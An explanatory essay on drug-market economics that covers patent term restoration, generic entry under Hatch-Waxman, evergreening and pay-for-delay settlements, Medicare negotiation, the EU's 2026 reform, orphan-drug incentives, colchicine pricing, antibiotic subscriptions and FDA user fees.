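When a developer applies for approval, it must name the patents that cover its drug. The FDA publishes them in a register called the Orange Book, without checking whether they are valid or relevant. A generic company that wants to sell its copy before a listed patent expires must explain why the patent should not stop it, and must notify the developer. If the developer sues promptly, the FDA must delay approving the copy for up to 30 months while the court considers the case, even if the patent later turns out to be invalid or irrelevant.

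According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA can approve the copy at once if the generic company wins within the 30 months. If the company loses, the FDA generally has to wait until the patent expires. If the 30 months end without a ruling, the FDA may approve the copy, and the company can either wait for the court or launch "at risk", meaning it may owe damages if it later loses.

When a generic company defeats a patent in court, every other generic company can enter the market too, so each has little reason to pay for the lawsuit. The act therefore gives the first challenger 180 days during which the other generics have to wait. Hemphill and Sampat give the example of a drug that sells $1 billion a year. They assume that generics take 80% of the market in their first year at prices 40% below the brand's, which saves buyers $320 million. A first challenger that had the generic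 market to itself would take in about $240 million in its 180 days.

The generic side of the act has clearly worked. Generics filled about one in five American prescriptions in 1984 and fill about nine in ten today. When a drug has one generic competitor, the generic costs about 61% as much as the brand, according to a study that Hemphill and Sampat cite, and the ratio falls further as more companies enter. Another study found that generics typically end up with at least 95% of a drug's sales. State laws increase their use by allowing or requiring pharmacists to substitute a generic for the brand, and insurers do so by charging patients less for generics. The generic companies' trade association estimates that generics saved buyers $445 billion in 2023. The developer often raises its price once generics arrive, because its remaining customers are the ones who insist on the brand.

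### Why long trials still mean short protection

The act's provisions for developers work less evenly. Suppose two companies each apply for a 20-year patent three years before they begin human trials, and the FDA takes a year to review each drug.

One of the drugs needs eight years of trials. By the time it is approved, 3 + 8 + 1 = 12 years of the patent have passed and 8 remain. The act restores half of the trial time and the whole year of review, or 4 + 1 = 5 years, so the effective patent life is 13 years.

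The other drug needs 14 years of trials, and 2 of its patent's 20 years remain when it is approved. Half the trial time plus the one year of review would add 8 years, but the law caps the extension at 5, so the effective patent life is 7 years.

The same arithmetic gives the other rows of this table.

| Years of trials | Patent years left at approval | Years restored | Effective patent life |
|---|---|---|---|
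| 4 | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| 6 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| 8 | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| 12 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 14 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

A developer loses no protection by extending its trials from four years to six. Beyond eight years, each further year of trials shortens its period of protected sales by a full year.

These figures assume that the Patent Office issues the patent before the trials begin. Time before the patent is issued does not count towards the extension, so a slow patent office would shorten it. The example also leaves out the drug's other patents and any challenge in court. If the patent had less than five years left even after the extension, the five-year exclusivity would still protect the drug after the patent expired.

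A company with a fourteen-year drug also waits longer for its first sale, which raises the capitalised cost. At a 10.5% return, money spent at the start of the trials grows by a further 82% over the six extra years. If both companies spent the same sum at the start, the one with the longer trials would have to earn about 2.6 times as much in each protected year to recover it. Real companies spread their spending over the trials, so the ratio would be lower.

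Real drugs follow the same pattern. Hemphill and Sampat examined 826 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1985 and 2020. Developers obtained patent extensions for 571 of them, averaging about three years. Of these extensions, 30% reached the maximum length (only two years for drugs already in trials in 1984), and the 14-year limit shortened another 26%. Generics arrived sooner after approval for drugs with long trials than for drugs with short ones.

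### Do companies avoid drugs that need long trials?

Budish, Roin and Williams tested this on cancer research in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?* (2015). The length of a cancer trial depends heavily on how long the patients live, because a trial that measures survival can't finish until enough of them have died to reveal a difference between the groups. In the two prostate cancer trials the economists give as an example, the median follow-up was 12.8 months for men whose cancer had spread and 9.1 years for men whose cancer had not.

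They counted the cancer trials in a National Cancer Institute registry from 1973 to 2011 and matched them with survival rates for each type and stage of cancer. The longer a group of patients usually lived, the fewer trials researchers ran for them. Trials of drugs to prevent cancer, which take the longest, were rare.

Patents may not be the reason, because people who are close to death may be more willing to try a new drug, and existing treatment for early tumours, which surgeons can often remove, may be harder to improve on. To test these explanations, the study used surrogate endpoints, which are measurements, such as tumour size, that a trial uses in place of the outcome patients care about, such as survival. For leukaemia and other blood cancers, regulators have long accepted surrogate endpoints based on blood-cell counts and bone marrow. These give results quickly, so trials can be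 short even when patients live for many years. Blood cancers with longer survival did not have fewer trials.

If patients with a longer life expectancy had less demand for new drugs, blood cancers should have shown the same shortage of trials as other cancers, but they didn't. This is fairly strong evidence that the length of trials affects what companies study. It is weaker than evidence from an experiment, because blood cancers differ from solid tumours in other ways. For instance, surgeons can't cut them out, so there may always have been more demand for drugs against them.

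Some shortage of long trials would also be reasonable. Society benefits less from a drug that arrives in twenty years than from an equally good one that arrives in five, so even a funder with no interest in profit would put more money into short projects. The economists therefore compared companies with public funders and found that the number of company trials fell more steeply as patient survival rose.

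Budish and colleagues suggest that the distortion could come from the fixed patent term or from short-termism, meaning that companies give too little weight to distant profits. Longer exclusivity would help if the patent term is the problem, but it would do little for a company that ignores any profit more than fifteen years away. Reliable surrogate endpoints would help in either case because they bring the profits closer, and research subsidies would make the trials cheaper.

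The study also estimated how much longer patients would have lived if other cancers had benefited from shorter trials, as blood cancers had. The estimated loss was about 890,000 years of life among Americans diagnosed in 2003. This rough figure assumes that solid tumours had good surrogate endpoints and that additional research on them would have succeeded as often as research on blood cancers. If a drug shrank tumours without lengthening lives, using tumour shrinkage as the surrogate would have led the regulator to approve it wrongly.

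### How developers lengthen their protection

The act allows a developer to extend only one patent per drug, but to list more than one. According to Hemphill and Sampat, the median number of listed patents rose from one for drugs approved in 1985–87 to seven for those approved in 2012–14. Most of the growth came from secondary patents, which cover features such as a tablet's coating, a variant of the molecule or a method of use. Developers apply for these about five years later, on average, than for primary patents, which cover the active ingredient, so secondary patents often expire later too. Critics call the practice of adding these later patents evergreening.

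Nominal patent protection has lengthened. The average time from a drug's approval to the end of its last listed patent rose from about 15 years for drugs approved in the mid-1980s to 18 years for those approved in 2000–02. But generic companies have responded by challenging patents more often. They challenged patents on about 21% of the drugs approved in 1985–87 and nearly 80% of those approved between 2005 and 2010. In cases that went to judgment, developers won 92% of the time when defending a primary patent but only 32% when defending a secondary one. These win rates may not hold for disputes that companies settled out of court.

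Hemphill and Sampat find that the challenges cancel out most of the extra protection. Drugs that first faced an approved generic between 2000 and 2023 did so an average of 13.0 years after the brand's approval, although their last patents ran for 17.5 years. The average has generally stayed between 12 and 14 years since 2000. Best-selling drugs had more patents than others, but they drew more challenges and lost their protection sooner.

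The 13-year average probably understates how long drugs go without generic competition. It leaves out drugs that still had no generic in 2023, which would include any that developers had protected most successfully. It also treats generics as available from the day the FDA approved them, though some go on sale later.

A developer and a generic company can agree to delay a generic. On Hemphill and Sampat's assumptions, a drug with sales of $1 billion a year would bring its developer only $200 million a year after a generic arrived, a loss of $800 million. The generic company would earn $480 million a year (ignoring manufacturing costs). The developer could therefore pay the generic company between $480 million and $800 million to stay off the market for a year, and both would be better off. Buyers would lose $320 million in savings.

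The tactic is much older than the act. In 1879 Bell Telephone settled a patent suit by paying Western Union many millions of dollars to stay out of the telephone business for over a decade. But the 180-day reward makes the tactic easier to use with drugs. Other generic companies have to wait behind the first challenger, so a developer that pays off one company may hold back all of them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hatch-Waxman Act* (2016) notes that some observers blame the act's structure for these settlements, while others see them as anticompetitive conduct.

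In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court allowed antitrust challenges to such deals, accepting that a large, unexplained payment from a patent owner to the company it is suing can be evidence that the two are sharing monopoly profits. Lower courts have since had to decide what counts as a payment, because a developer can overpay the generic company for an unrelated service or promise not to sell an unbranded version of its own drug during the 180 days.

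Developers can also move patients to a new version of a drug shortly before generics of the old one arrive. Pharmacists can't automatically substitute the old drug's generic for the new version, so the generic has few prescriptions left to fill. A developer can also send the FDA formal petitions just before it approves a copy, because the agency has to answer them.

Other responses target weak patents. In 2023 and 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, challenged many Orange Book listings as improper. Hemphill and Sampat propose that the Patent Office examine a patent again when a developer lists it. This seems practical because companies added only 645 patents to the 2023 Orange Book, and the office receives more than 600,000 applications a year. Hemphill and Sampat also suggest making developers pay if they delay a generic with a patent that later fails in court.

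Even abolishing secondary patents would have a limited effect on spending. Of the patented drugs in Hemphill and Sampat's data for 2019, 40% had only secondary patents, and those drugs accounted for about a quarter of the group's $134 billion in sales. Primary patents would still have protected the other drugs.

### Medicare's nine-year and thirteen-year rules

Patents and exclusivity determine when competitors may enter. A government that buys drugs can also limit how long it pays the full price, even if no copies exist. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 did this for Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people over 65. Medicare may negotiate the prices of some of the drugs it spends most on, if they have no generic or biosimilar competitor. The lower price can take effect about nine years after approval for ordinary drugs and about thirteen for biological ones.

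In the earlier example, the drug with eight years of trials had 13 years of patent protection, so Medicare's lower price could take effect four years before the patent ended. The drug with fourteen years of trials had only seven years of protection, and generics would probably arrive before Medicare could act. The rule therefore reduces revenue most for drugs that finished their trials quickly, which slightly narrows the gap between short and long projects.

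However, the rule creates its own distortions. It favours biological drugs over pills, because biological drugs get four more years at full price. It also weakens the incentive to study new uses for a drug after its approval. Companies often win approval for a cancer drug in patients with advanced disease and then test it at earlier stages, where trials take longer. If a company starts a six-year trial when its pill is first approved, it will have only three years of full-price sales to Medicare left when the trial ends.

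Estimates of the law's effect on research differ widely. In 2022 the Congressional Budget Office expected it to prevent about 13 of the 1,300 drugs, or 1%, that companies would otherwise introduce over thirty years. Tomas Philipson and Troy Durie, economists at the University of Chicago, had estimated in 2021 that an earlier version of the bill would prevent 135 drugs by 2039. They calculated that the bill would cut the industry's revenue by 12% and that companies would cut research by 18.5% in response. The budget office expected companies to change far fewer of their decisions about which drugs to take into trials than Philipson and Durie did.

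Both estimates are forecasts and have been little tested. The first negotiated prices, for ten drugs, took effect in January 2026. If price negotiation leads companies to drop early-stage projects, most of the missing drugs would have reached the market in the 2030s. Even then, economists will need to know how many drugs would have appeared without price negotiation, the same problem Peltzman had with the 1962 law.

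Congress has already changed the rules once, in a budget law of July 2025 that widened the exemption for rare-disease drugs. A drug can now treat several rare diseases without becoming open to negotiation. If it is later approved for a common disease, its nine or thirteen years start only then. In an executive order of April 2025, President Trump also called for giving pills the same thirteen years as biological drugs, and members of Congress have introduced the EPIC Act to do this. The change would remove the bias against pills, but Medicare would pay the full price for longer.

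### The European Union's reform of 2026

Existing EU rules give a new drug two consecutive periods of regulatory exclusivity. During the first eight years after approval, called data protection, competitors may not rely on the developer's trial data. During the next two years, called market protection, they may use the data to apply for approval but may not sell a copy. The developer gets another year if it proves an important new use for the drug during the first eight years.

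The European Commission wanted to cut data protection to six years, but the drug industry's European federation objected, according to Health Policy Watch's *EU clinches pharma reform*. The final law keeps data protection at eight years and cuts market protection to one year. A developer can earn back the lost year by meeting certain conditions. *EU Pharma Package Approved* (2026), a guide by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, sets out these conditions and the other terms.

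| Protection | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | 8 years | 8 years |
| Market protection | 2 years | 1 year |
| Extra for unmet need, or for certain trials | none | 1 year |
| Extra for an important new use | 1 year | 1 year |
| Usual maximum | 11 years | 11 years |

A company that develops a priority antibiotic can also earn a voucher worth one more year, and rare-disease drugs have separate terms.

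A drug can earn the extra year in the third row in two ways. The first is to meet an unmet medical need. According to DG SANTE's *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026), a presentation by the Commission's health department, this means treating a life-threatening or severely debilitating disease for which the EU has authorised no drug, or improving meaningfully on existing treatments. The second is open only to drugs with a new active substance. The developer must run comparative trials and either test the drug's efficacy in more than one member state or apply for EU approval no later than ninety days after the first application elsewhere.

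The condition on comparative trials makes exclusivity a reward for evidence. Companies can often win approval by showing that a drug works better than a placebo, which leaves doctors to guess whether it is better than what they already prescribe. But a developer will run a comparative trial only if the extra year is worth more than the trial costs, and phase 3 testing can cost over $100 million. If generics took 80% of a drug's sales in their first year, delaying them by a year would save the developer $800 million in sales on a drug that sells $1 billion a year, but only $40 million on one that sells $50 million. The extra year is worth nothing if the drug's patents last longer than its regulatory protection. A company may also avoid a comparative trial because it could show that its drug is no better than an older one.

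The reform also makes a company's market protection depend on supplying its drug to member states that ask for it. Companies often launch a drug first in the countries that pay most, and patients in other member states wait. According to DG SANTE, a member state will have a year after a drug's authorisation to ask the company to supply it. A company that has not supplied the drug within three years can lose its market protection.

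The European Parliament gave final approval on 25 November 2026. The law enters into force on 23 December 2026, and most of it applies from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), an announcement by a European network for research on children's medicines. Until then, the old protection periods apply.

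## Rare diseases, old drugs and antibiotics: where exclusivity pays and where it fails

A year without competitors is worth only what a company can earn in that year. As a rough formula:

reward = years without copies × patients treated per year × (price − cost of supply)

Exclusivity gives a company more years without competitors and lets it charge more, but it doesn't increase the number of patients. Companies that sell drugs for rare diseases make up for having few patients by charging very high prices. An old drug usually has several makers already, so a company that pays to test it can't keep the others from benefiting. Doctors use new antibiotics as little as possible to keep them effective, which limits sales.

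### How strongly sales steer research

Exclusivity can work only if companies develop more drugs where they expect higher sales. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, tested this using changes in demand caused by the ageing of the baby boomers, the large generation of Americans born after the Second World War. They chose changes that no drug company could have caused because a good new drug creates sales of its own, so comparing sales and new drugs across diseases would not prove that higher expected sales lead to more drugs.

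Acemoglu and Linn sorted the drugs that the FDA approved between 1970 and 2000 into 33 categories. They used household surveys from 1996–98 to estimate the share of its income that each age group spent on each category. To calculate how the potential market for each category changed, they held those shares fixed and let only the number and income of people at each age vary. For example, the middle-aged might spend 0.3% of their income on some type of drug and the young 0.1%. If the income of the middle-aged grows from $1,000 billion to $1,500 billion while that of the young falls from $1,000 billion to $800 billion, the potential market grows from $4.0 billion to $5.3 billion, even though each group still spends the same share of its income on the drug.

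When a drug category's potential market grew by 1%, companies introduced about 4% more new non-generic drugs in it. For drugs with a new active ingredient, the increase was 4% to 6%. The number of these drugs introduced rose with both the current size of the market and its size five years later. Since research starts long before approval, Acemoglu and Linn conclude that companies plan for changes in demand 10 to 20 years ahead.

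Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, found a much weaker response. They used sales in fourteen countries instead of the United States alone, and predicted each market's size from population, national income and the number of deaths from the relevant diseases. On average, a 10% larger market attracted 2.3% more new drugs. At that rate, about $2.5 billion of extra lifetime sales leads to one more drug.

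The two estimates, 4 and 0.23, are closer than they look. Acemoglu and Linn measured potential markets, and they estimate that actual sales grew by about 4% for each 1% of growth in potential. Their figure is therefore about 1 when measured against actual sales, which is still about four times the other estimate. Dubois and colleagues defend the lower number by arguing that each new drug in a crowded class earns less and that companies make the easiest discoveries first. Their sales data are also better. Pfizer helped to fund the institute where some of them worked, but a drug company is unlikely to have wanted this result, since it implies that price cuts do little harm to research.

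The 0.23 figure is an average over diseases that differ a good deal. When the researchers assumed that every disease responds alike, they got 0.10. If 0.23 holds for Medicare price negotiation, the 12% loss of revenue that Philipson and Durie predicted would lead to about 3% fewer new drugs.

Higher sales also seem to affect some stages of research more than others. When Medicare began to cover prescription drugs in 2006, the market for drugs that older people take grew suddenly. Blume-Kohout and Sood, whose work Dubois and colleagues summarise, found that early-stage trials rose by about 2.8% for each 1% of growth in the market. *Market Size and Research* (Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, 2021) examined the biomedical research that comes before drug development and found no causal effect in the following decade. A bigger reward may therefore bring more candidates into trials without producing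 the discoveries that lead to later candidates.

### The Orphan Drug Act of 1983

A trial for a rare disease costs about as much as one for a common disease, and sometimes costs more because patients are hard to find. The company in the earlier worked example needed $296 million a year for ten years to recover its costs. That is about $1,500 per patient per year with 200,000 patients, but $592,000 with 500. In 1983 few companies expected anyone to pay such prices, and patients' groups lobbied Congress for help.

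The Orphan Drug Act gave companies a tax credit for half the cost of their trials and seven years of exclusivity. *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* (Bagley, Berger and colleagues, 2019) describes how the terms have changed. At first, a company had to show that it could not expect to recover its costs from American sales. This was difficult and expensive to prove, and few companies tried. A year later Congress replaced the test with a limit of 200,000 American patients. The health department's inspector general later called the number arbitrary and traced it to estimates of how many people had narcolepsy and multiple sclerosis. Congress has kept that limit, but in 2017 it cut the tax credit to 25%. Companies are also exempt from the FDA's fee for reviewing an application.

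Bagley and colleagues count 10 rare-disease drugs approved in the decade before the Orphan Drug Act and 274 between 2006 and 2015. The first number may be too low, since *Incentives for orphan drug research and development in the United States* reports that 58 drugs approved between 1967 and 1983 could have qualified as orphan drugs, or between three and four a year. Even on that count, annual approvals rose about eightfold. By 2022, rare-disease drugs made up 49% of the FDA's new approvals (Fermaglich and Miller, 2023, *A comprehensive study of the rare diseases and conditions*).

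Much else changed over those decades, including the sequencing of the human genome and insurers' willingness to pay. To isolate the act's effect, *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?* (Yin, 2006) compared 1,023 diseases below the 200,000 limit with 148 uncommon diseases above it. A general trend in science or business should have increased trials in both groups. Between 1981 and 1994, the act raised the number of new trials for the rare diseases by 68% relative to the others.

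In the first three years after Congress set the limit, new trials for rare diseases ran at nearly three times the rate Yin would otherwise have expected, but the effect then fell by more than half. It lasted for diseases with between 100,000 and 200,000 patients but mostly faded for those with fewer than 100,000, probably because companies had tested existing molecules and then run out. In the published version of this research, *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (2008), Yin attributes the difference to the form of the subsidy. A tax credit makes trials cheaper but does not raise revenue, so it helps less where potential revenue is small.

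Yin attributes the whole effect to the tax credit and leaves exclusivity out of the model, reasoning that companies could patent most of these drugs anyway. This probably overstates the tax credit's role. According to a study that Bagley and colleagues cite, exclusivity outlasted the patents on half of the rare-disease drugs approved between 1985 and 1994. The two incentives arrived together and applied to the same diseases, so Yin's comparison can't show how much each contributed. Exclusivity has mattered less since then, outlasting the patents on only 18% of the drugs approved between 2005 and 2014.

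### Prices and divided diseases

The act assumes that drugs for small groups of patients lose money. This assumption was reasonable in 1983 but is often wrong now. In the insurance records that Bagley and colleagues analysed, rare-disease drugs accounted for 7.3% of spending on brand-name drugs in 1995–2005 and 20.6% in 2006–2016. Dividing their spending figures by their patient numbers gives a rough idea of prices. Annual spending per patient on a rare-disease drug in use rose from about $1,080 to about $3,570, compared with a rise from about $200 to about $380 for other brand-name drugs.

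A company that expects to charge that much might develop the drug without any help, and taxpayers would then get nothing in return for the credit, which came to $2.3 billion in 2017. The number of patients is a poor guide to which drugs need the subsidy. Congress's first test, whether a drug could pay for itself, was the right one, but companies could not easily tell in advance. The 200,000-patient limit is easy to apply, but drugs that would have made money anyway also qualify.

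Exclusivity may also be unnecessary for some of the rarest diseases, since a generic company has little reason to enter a market with a few hundred patients. The developer may remain the only seller long after its legal protection ends.

A company can also get under the limit by dividing a common disease, for example by seeking approval for a lung cancer drug only in patients with one particular mutation. Kesselheim, Treasure and Joffe (2017), in *Biomarker-Defined Subsets of Common Diseases*, found that drugs for subsets like this, defined by a measurable trait such as a mutation, made up 16% of rare-disease approvals between 2009 and 2015. Dividing a disease may be good medicine, because a drug that blocks a mutated protein will not help patients who lack the mutation. It may also let a company collect the subsidy for a drug that doctors will prescribe to everyone with the disease.

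Yin looked for evidence to distinguish the two motives. Companies rarely divided diseases that already qualified as rare, although better targeting would have helped those patients too. They ran significantly more trials for subdivisions of diseases that were slightly too common to qualify. Doctors also prescribed the resulting drugs far beyond the approved group of patients.

The 2006 draft estimated that a quarter of the trials the act had produced were for such artificial divisions. The later study, Yin's *R&D policy, agency costs and innovation in personalized medicine* (2009), found that subdivisions of common diseases made up half of the whole response to the act. Companies would have done only 10% of that work without the act, or about 5% of the total response, which Yin calls modest. This estimate covers only work that would have happened anyway, so it leaves out new trials for a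 common disease under a rare label. Those trials may be useful research, but they are not what Congress meant to encourage.

Over forty years, according to Fermaglich and Miller, companies won approval for drugs against 392 of the 7,000 to 10,000 rare diseases that researchers have described, leaving about 95% without an approved drug. Cancers account for 38% of the approvals, partly because public money had paid for much of the underlying science. This fits the finding that markets produce drugs more readily than new biological knowledge. Seven years without competitors is worth little to a company if nobody understands what causes the disease.

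### Colchicine: one trial and a fiftyfold price rise

Doctors have used colchicine, a drug from the autumn crocus, to treat gout for centuries. Several American companies sold it for about 9 cents a pill. None had FDA approval, because the drug was older than the law that required it. In 2006 the FDA began a programme to bring such medicines under the modern rules, and URL Pharma sought approval for colchicine under it.

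URL Pharma ran a one-week trial of colchicine in 185 patients, according to RheumNow's *Colchicine Approval Took a Huge Toll on CMS* (2020). The trial compared a high dose of 4.8 milligrams over six hours with a low dose of 1.8 milligrams over one hour and with a placebo. The Rheumatologist, a magazine for specialists in joint disease, reports that the low dose worked about as well as the high one and caused no more side effects than the placebo. This was useful to know because high doses of colchicine cause severe diarrhoea and an overdose can kill.

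The FDA approved URL Pharma's version of colchicine, Colcrys, in 2009. The agency granted it three years of exclusivity for gout and seven, under the Orphan Drug Act, for familial Mediterranean fever, a rare inherited disease. URL Pharma sued the other makers, and the FDA ordered the unapproved versions off the market. The price rose to about $5 a pill, according to Harvard Medical School.

Some rheumatologists doubted that the trial had taught them much. Edward Fudman, who practised in Texas, told the magazine that nobody still used the high dose and that the company had "set up a straw man to knock it down". He added in *Depth of NDA Research Questioned* (Ullman, 2010) that researchers had already published 254 clinical trials of colchicine. The criticism seems a little harsh, although the benefit was small compared with the cost. If some doctors were still prescribing the high dose, a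 clean comparison would have helped their patients, and the company also studied how colchicine interacts with other medicines.

Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans with low incomes, spent $1.1 million on colchicine in 2008 and $32.2 million in 2017, according to MDedge's *Colchicine a case study for what's wrong with U.S. drug pricing*. Higher prices account for 58% of the increase, or about $18 million a year. By 2017, the exclusivity for gout had been over for five years and generics were on sale. UCLA Health describes a study of people with employers' insurance that links the price rise to lower use of the drug, though the study had no comparison group and lacked data on how severe each patient's gout was.

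### Why nobody tests a drug that anyone may copy

For decades no other maker of colchicine had run the trial that URL Pharma ran, however easy it is to criticise the company's behaviour. Suppose a company thinks an old pill might also prevent heart attacks, and testing this would cost $10 million. If the trial succeeds, patients will take another 100 million pills a year. Five companies make the pill, sell equal amounts and earn 2 cents on each. Together they would earn an extra $2 million a year, but the company that paid for the trial would get only $400,000 of it and would need 25 years to recover its money, even ignoring interest. The other four would each earn the same $400,000 a year without paying for the trial, so every company does better to wait for another to run it.

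The 1984 law's three years of exclusivity are usually worth little for a new use of an old pill. The FDA will not approve a generic for the new use during those years, but doctors can prescribe the existing generics for it, and pharmacists will dispense the cheapest one.

Colchicine was unusual because none of its makers had approval, so once URL Pharma obtained it, the regulator could remove the others from the market. The reward was far too large for the work. URL Pharma learned something about the dose for a gout attack, and in return it could charge fifty times the old price to every patient who already took the drug. The reward depended on how many people used colchicine, regardless of the trial's value, which depended on how much it changed their treatment.

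Governments can avoid the problem by paying for the trial. Works in Progress describes a later study, LoDoCo2, which followed 5,522 people with chronic heart disease for a median of more than two years and found that colchicine reduced heart attacks and strokes. Australian and Dutch public research agencies helped to fund it. This is push funding, which pays for research as it is done. The public pays for the trial once and can keep buying the pill at the generic price. But officials have to choose which old drugs deserve a trial, and the public pays whether or not the drug works.

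### Achaogen and the antibiotic nobody bought

Bacteria that survive an antibiotic multiply and spread, so each use of the drug helps make it less effective. When a new antibiotic works against bacteria that resist the others, doctors keep it for patients who have no alternative. This is sound medicine, but it removes most of the sales the developer hoped would cover its costs.

Achaogen, a small Californian company, developed plazomicin to treat infections with bacteria that resist carbapenems, which are antibiotics of last resort. The US government's biomedical research authority, BARDA, contributed more than $100 million. The FDA approved plazomicin in June 2018 for complicated urinary tract infections. It refused approval for bloodstream infections, which are more dangerous, because the company had enrolled only a few dozen patients with resistant infections in its trial. Drugs for rare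 emergencies are also hard to sell because so few patients need them.

Plazomicin brought in less than $1 million in the rest of 2018. Achaogen still had to pay for manufacturing, a sales force and the further studies the FDA required, and investors would not lend it more. It filed for bankruptcy in April 2019, less than ten months after the approval. Cipla, an Indian company, bought most of the rights to the drug. Melinta, another American antibiotics company, filed for bankruptcy that December.

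Makers of rare-disease drugs also have few patients, and they survive by charging more. Antibiotic companies find this much harder. A patient with a rare inherited disease may take a drug for life, whereas a course of antibiotics lasts a week or two. Hospitals can often try a cheap older antibiotic first, and American hospitals have a financial reason to, because Medicare generally pays them a fixed sum per admission and an expensive drug comes out of that sum. If 3,000 patients a year needed a new antibiotic and the company earned $10,000 per course above the cost of supply, it would make $30 million a year, about a tenth of the $296 million the worked example requires. To reach that target, it would have to earn almost $99,000 per course.

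### Five more years of almost no sales

Congress had tried to help in 2012 with the GAIN Act, which gave antibiotics against serious infections five more years of exclusivity, for a total of ten years if the drug had a new active ingredient. Plazomicin qualified, so the FDA could not have approved a generic copy before 2028, but Achaogen went bankrupt within a year of the drug's approval.

The extra years begin only when the ordinary exclusivity ends. At a 10.5% rate of return, profits of $30 million a year in years six to ten after approval are worth about $68 million on the day of approval. Even this value assumes the drug has no patents. If its patents last 13 years, as is common, they would block copies for longer than the extended exclusivity, and the act would add nothing.

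The extension may be worth more for an antibiotic whose sales grow late, as resistance to older drugs spreads. It also seems to have had some effect on research, since antibiotic innovation partly recovered after 2012 from a decades-long decline. But the recovery includes patents and early projects as well as finished drugs. An incentive that encourages companies to start work but leaves them without income after approval may lead to more bankruptcies like Achaogen's.

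### Paying for access instead of use

Under a subscription, the buyer pays the company a fixed annual fee to make an antibiotic available, however much of it doctors use. Economists call this delinkage, because it separates the company's revenue from the volume it sells. The number of patients treated drops out of the formula at the start of this section, and the buyer sets the reward directly.

If a company earns $10,000 on each course of an antibiotic, it has a reason to send salespeople to hospitals, and every unnecessary course they sell speeds up resistance. Under a fixed fee, more prescriptions bring in no more money, so the company can do without most of its sales force. But it then has a reason to supply too little, because each additional course costs money to make and earns nothing. The contract therefore has to oblige the company to deliver whatever hospitals order.

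England's National Health Service (NHS) signed the first full contracts of this kind in 2022, one with Pfizer for ceftazidime-avibactam and one with Shionogi for cefiderocol. Each company receives up to £10 million a year for up to ten years. Before the NHS set the fees, NICE, its advisory body on value for money, assessed what the drugs were worth, including benefits that an ordinary assessment leaves out, such as the security of having an effective drug in reserve. The government extended the scheme to the whole United Kingdom in 2024. Under the new rules, assessors score each antibiotic, and a better score earns a higher fee, from £5 million to £20 million a year in England.

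The contracts show that a health service can set a price for an antibiotic that doesn't depend on how many doses it uses. It is too early to tell whether subscriptions lead to new drugs, because the first two antibiotics covered were already on the market, and a company that began human trials in response to the 2022 contracts would, at the usual pace, win approval around 2030.

The fee is also too small to cover the cost of developing a drug by itself. Discounted at 10.5% a year, £10 million a year for ten years is worth about £60 million at the start, perhaps a tenth of the median development cost. England accounts for a little under 3% of the world's economic output, so if every country paid in proportion to its income, the total would be about £350 million a year, which would be enough. But resistance and the benefits of a new antibiotic both spread across borders, so each government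 has a reason to let others pay. Sweden and Japan have tried a weaker version, in which the state tops up a company's sales if they fall below a guaranteed minimum.

The European Union's new voucher for priority antibiotics also rewards developers with exclusivity, but the extra year of protection doesn't have to go to the antibiotic. The developer can use it on a different drug or sell the voucher to another company. The FDA's review vouchers can also be sold, but they give the holder a faster decision instead of longer protection. Since an extra year can protect $800 million of sales on a billion-dollar drug, the antibiotic developer could receive several hundred million dollars even if it sold none of the antibiotic.

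Much of a voucher's appeal is that no government has to budget for it. Buyers of the drug whose protection it extends pay instead, because they wait a year longer for cheaper copies. The size of the reward also depends on which best-selling drugs are near the end of their protection, and has little to do with how useful the antibiotic is. A subscription's cost is more visible to taxpayers, but the buyer can match the fee to the antibiotic's usefulness.

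The United States accounts for about a quarter of world output, so its absence leaves the largest gap. The PASTEUR Act, which senators Michael Bennet and Todd Young first introduced in 2020, would create federal subscriptions worth between $750 million and $3 billion per antibiotic, over up to ten years. Spread over ten years, the largest would pay $300 million a year, almost exactly what the company in the worked example needs. The 2023 version set aside $6 billion, enough for two contracts at the top of the range or eight at the bottom. The 2020, 2021 and 2023 versions all lapsed without passing.

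Some critics of the bill object that it would reward drugs backed by weak evidence. The FDA often approves an antibiotic on proof that it is not much worse than an existing one against ordinary infections, because patients with resistant infections are hard to enrol in trials. A government could therefore pay $3 billion for a drug that nobody has shown to work against infections that resist existing drugs. It could reduce that risk by starting with a low fee and raising it when the company produces results in patients with resistant infections. The company would then have a reason to run the kind of trial that Achaogen could not complete, although the patients would still be as hard to find.

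## Faster drug approval since 1992: user fees, deadlines and provisional evidence

A regulator can approve drugs sooner by reviewing applications faster or by accepting less evidence. The United States began to do both in 1992. Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviews in return for committing to deadlines, and the agency adopted a rule for approving drugs for serious diseases on provisional evidence. An agency with enough staff can review applications faster without approving more bad drugs, but accepting less evidence will let some through, though patients may still benefit overall.

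### Fees in exchange for deadlines

Around 1990 the FDA took more than two years, on average, to decide whether to approve a new drug. Companies had good reason to pay for a faster decision, since one more year of waiting added nearly $190 million to the cost of an approved drug in the earlier worked example. But they did not want Congress to cut the FDA's tax funding by whatever they paid, and they wanted the agency to commit to faster decisions in return.

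The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 introduced a fee that companies pay with each drug application. In the 2026 fiscal year, the fee was about $4.7 million for an application containing clinical data. The law does not allow the fees to replace tax funding. In return for the fees, the FDA agreed to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline of six months for "priority" drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatment, and twelve months for the rest, later cut to ten.

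The fees expire every five years unless Congress renews them. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) explains that this pressures the agency to meet the deadlines, because it could lose tens of millions of dollars for staff if it missed them.

A company pays the same fee whether the FDA approves or refuses its drug, and the agency can meet its deadline with either decision. The consultant Steven Grossman told the trade publication BioSpace that the fee buys timely reviews and more FDA reviewers, but not approval.

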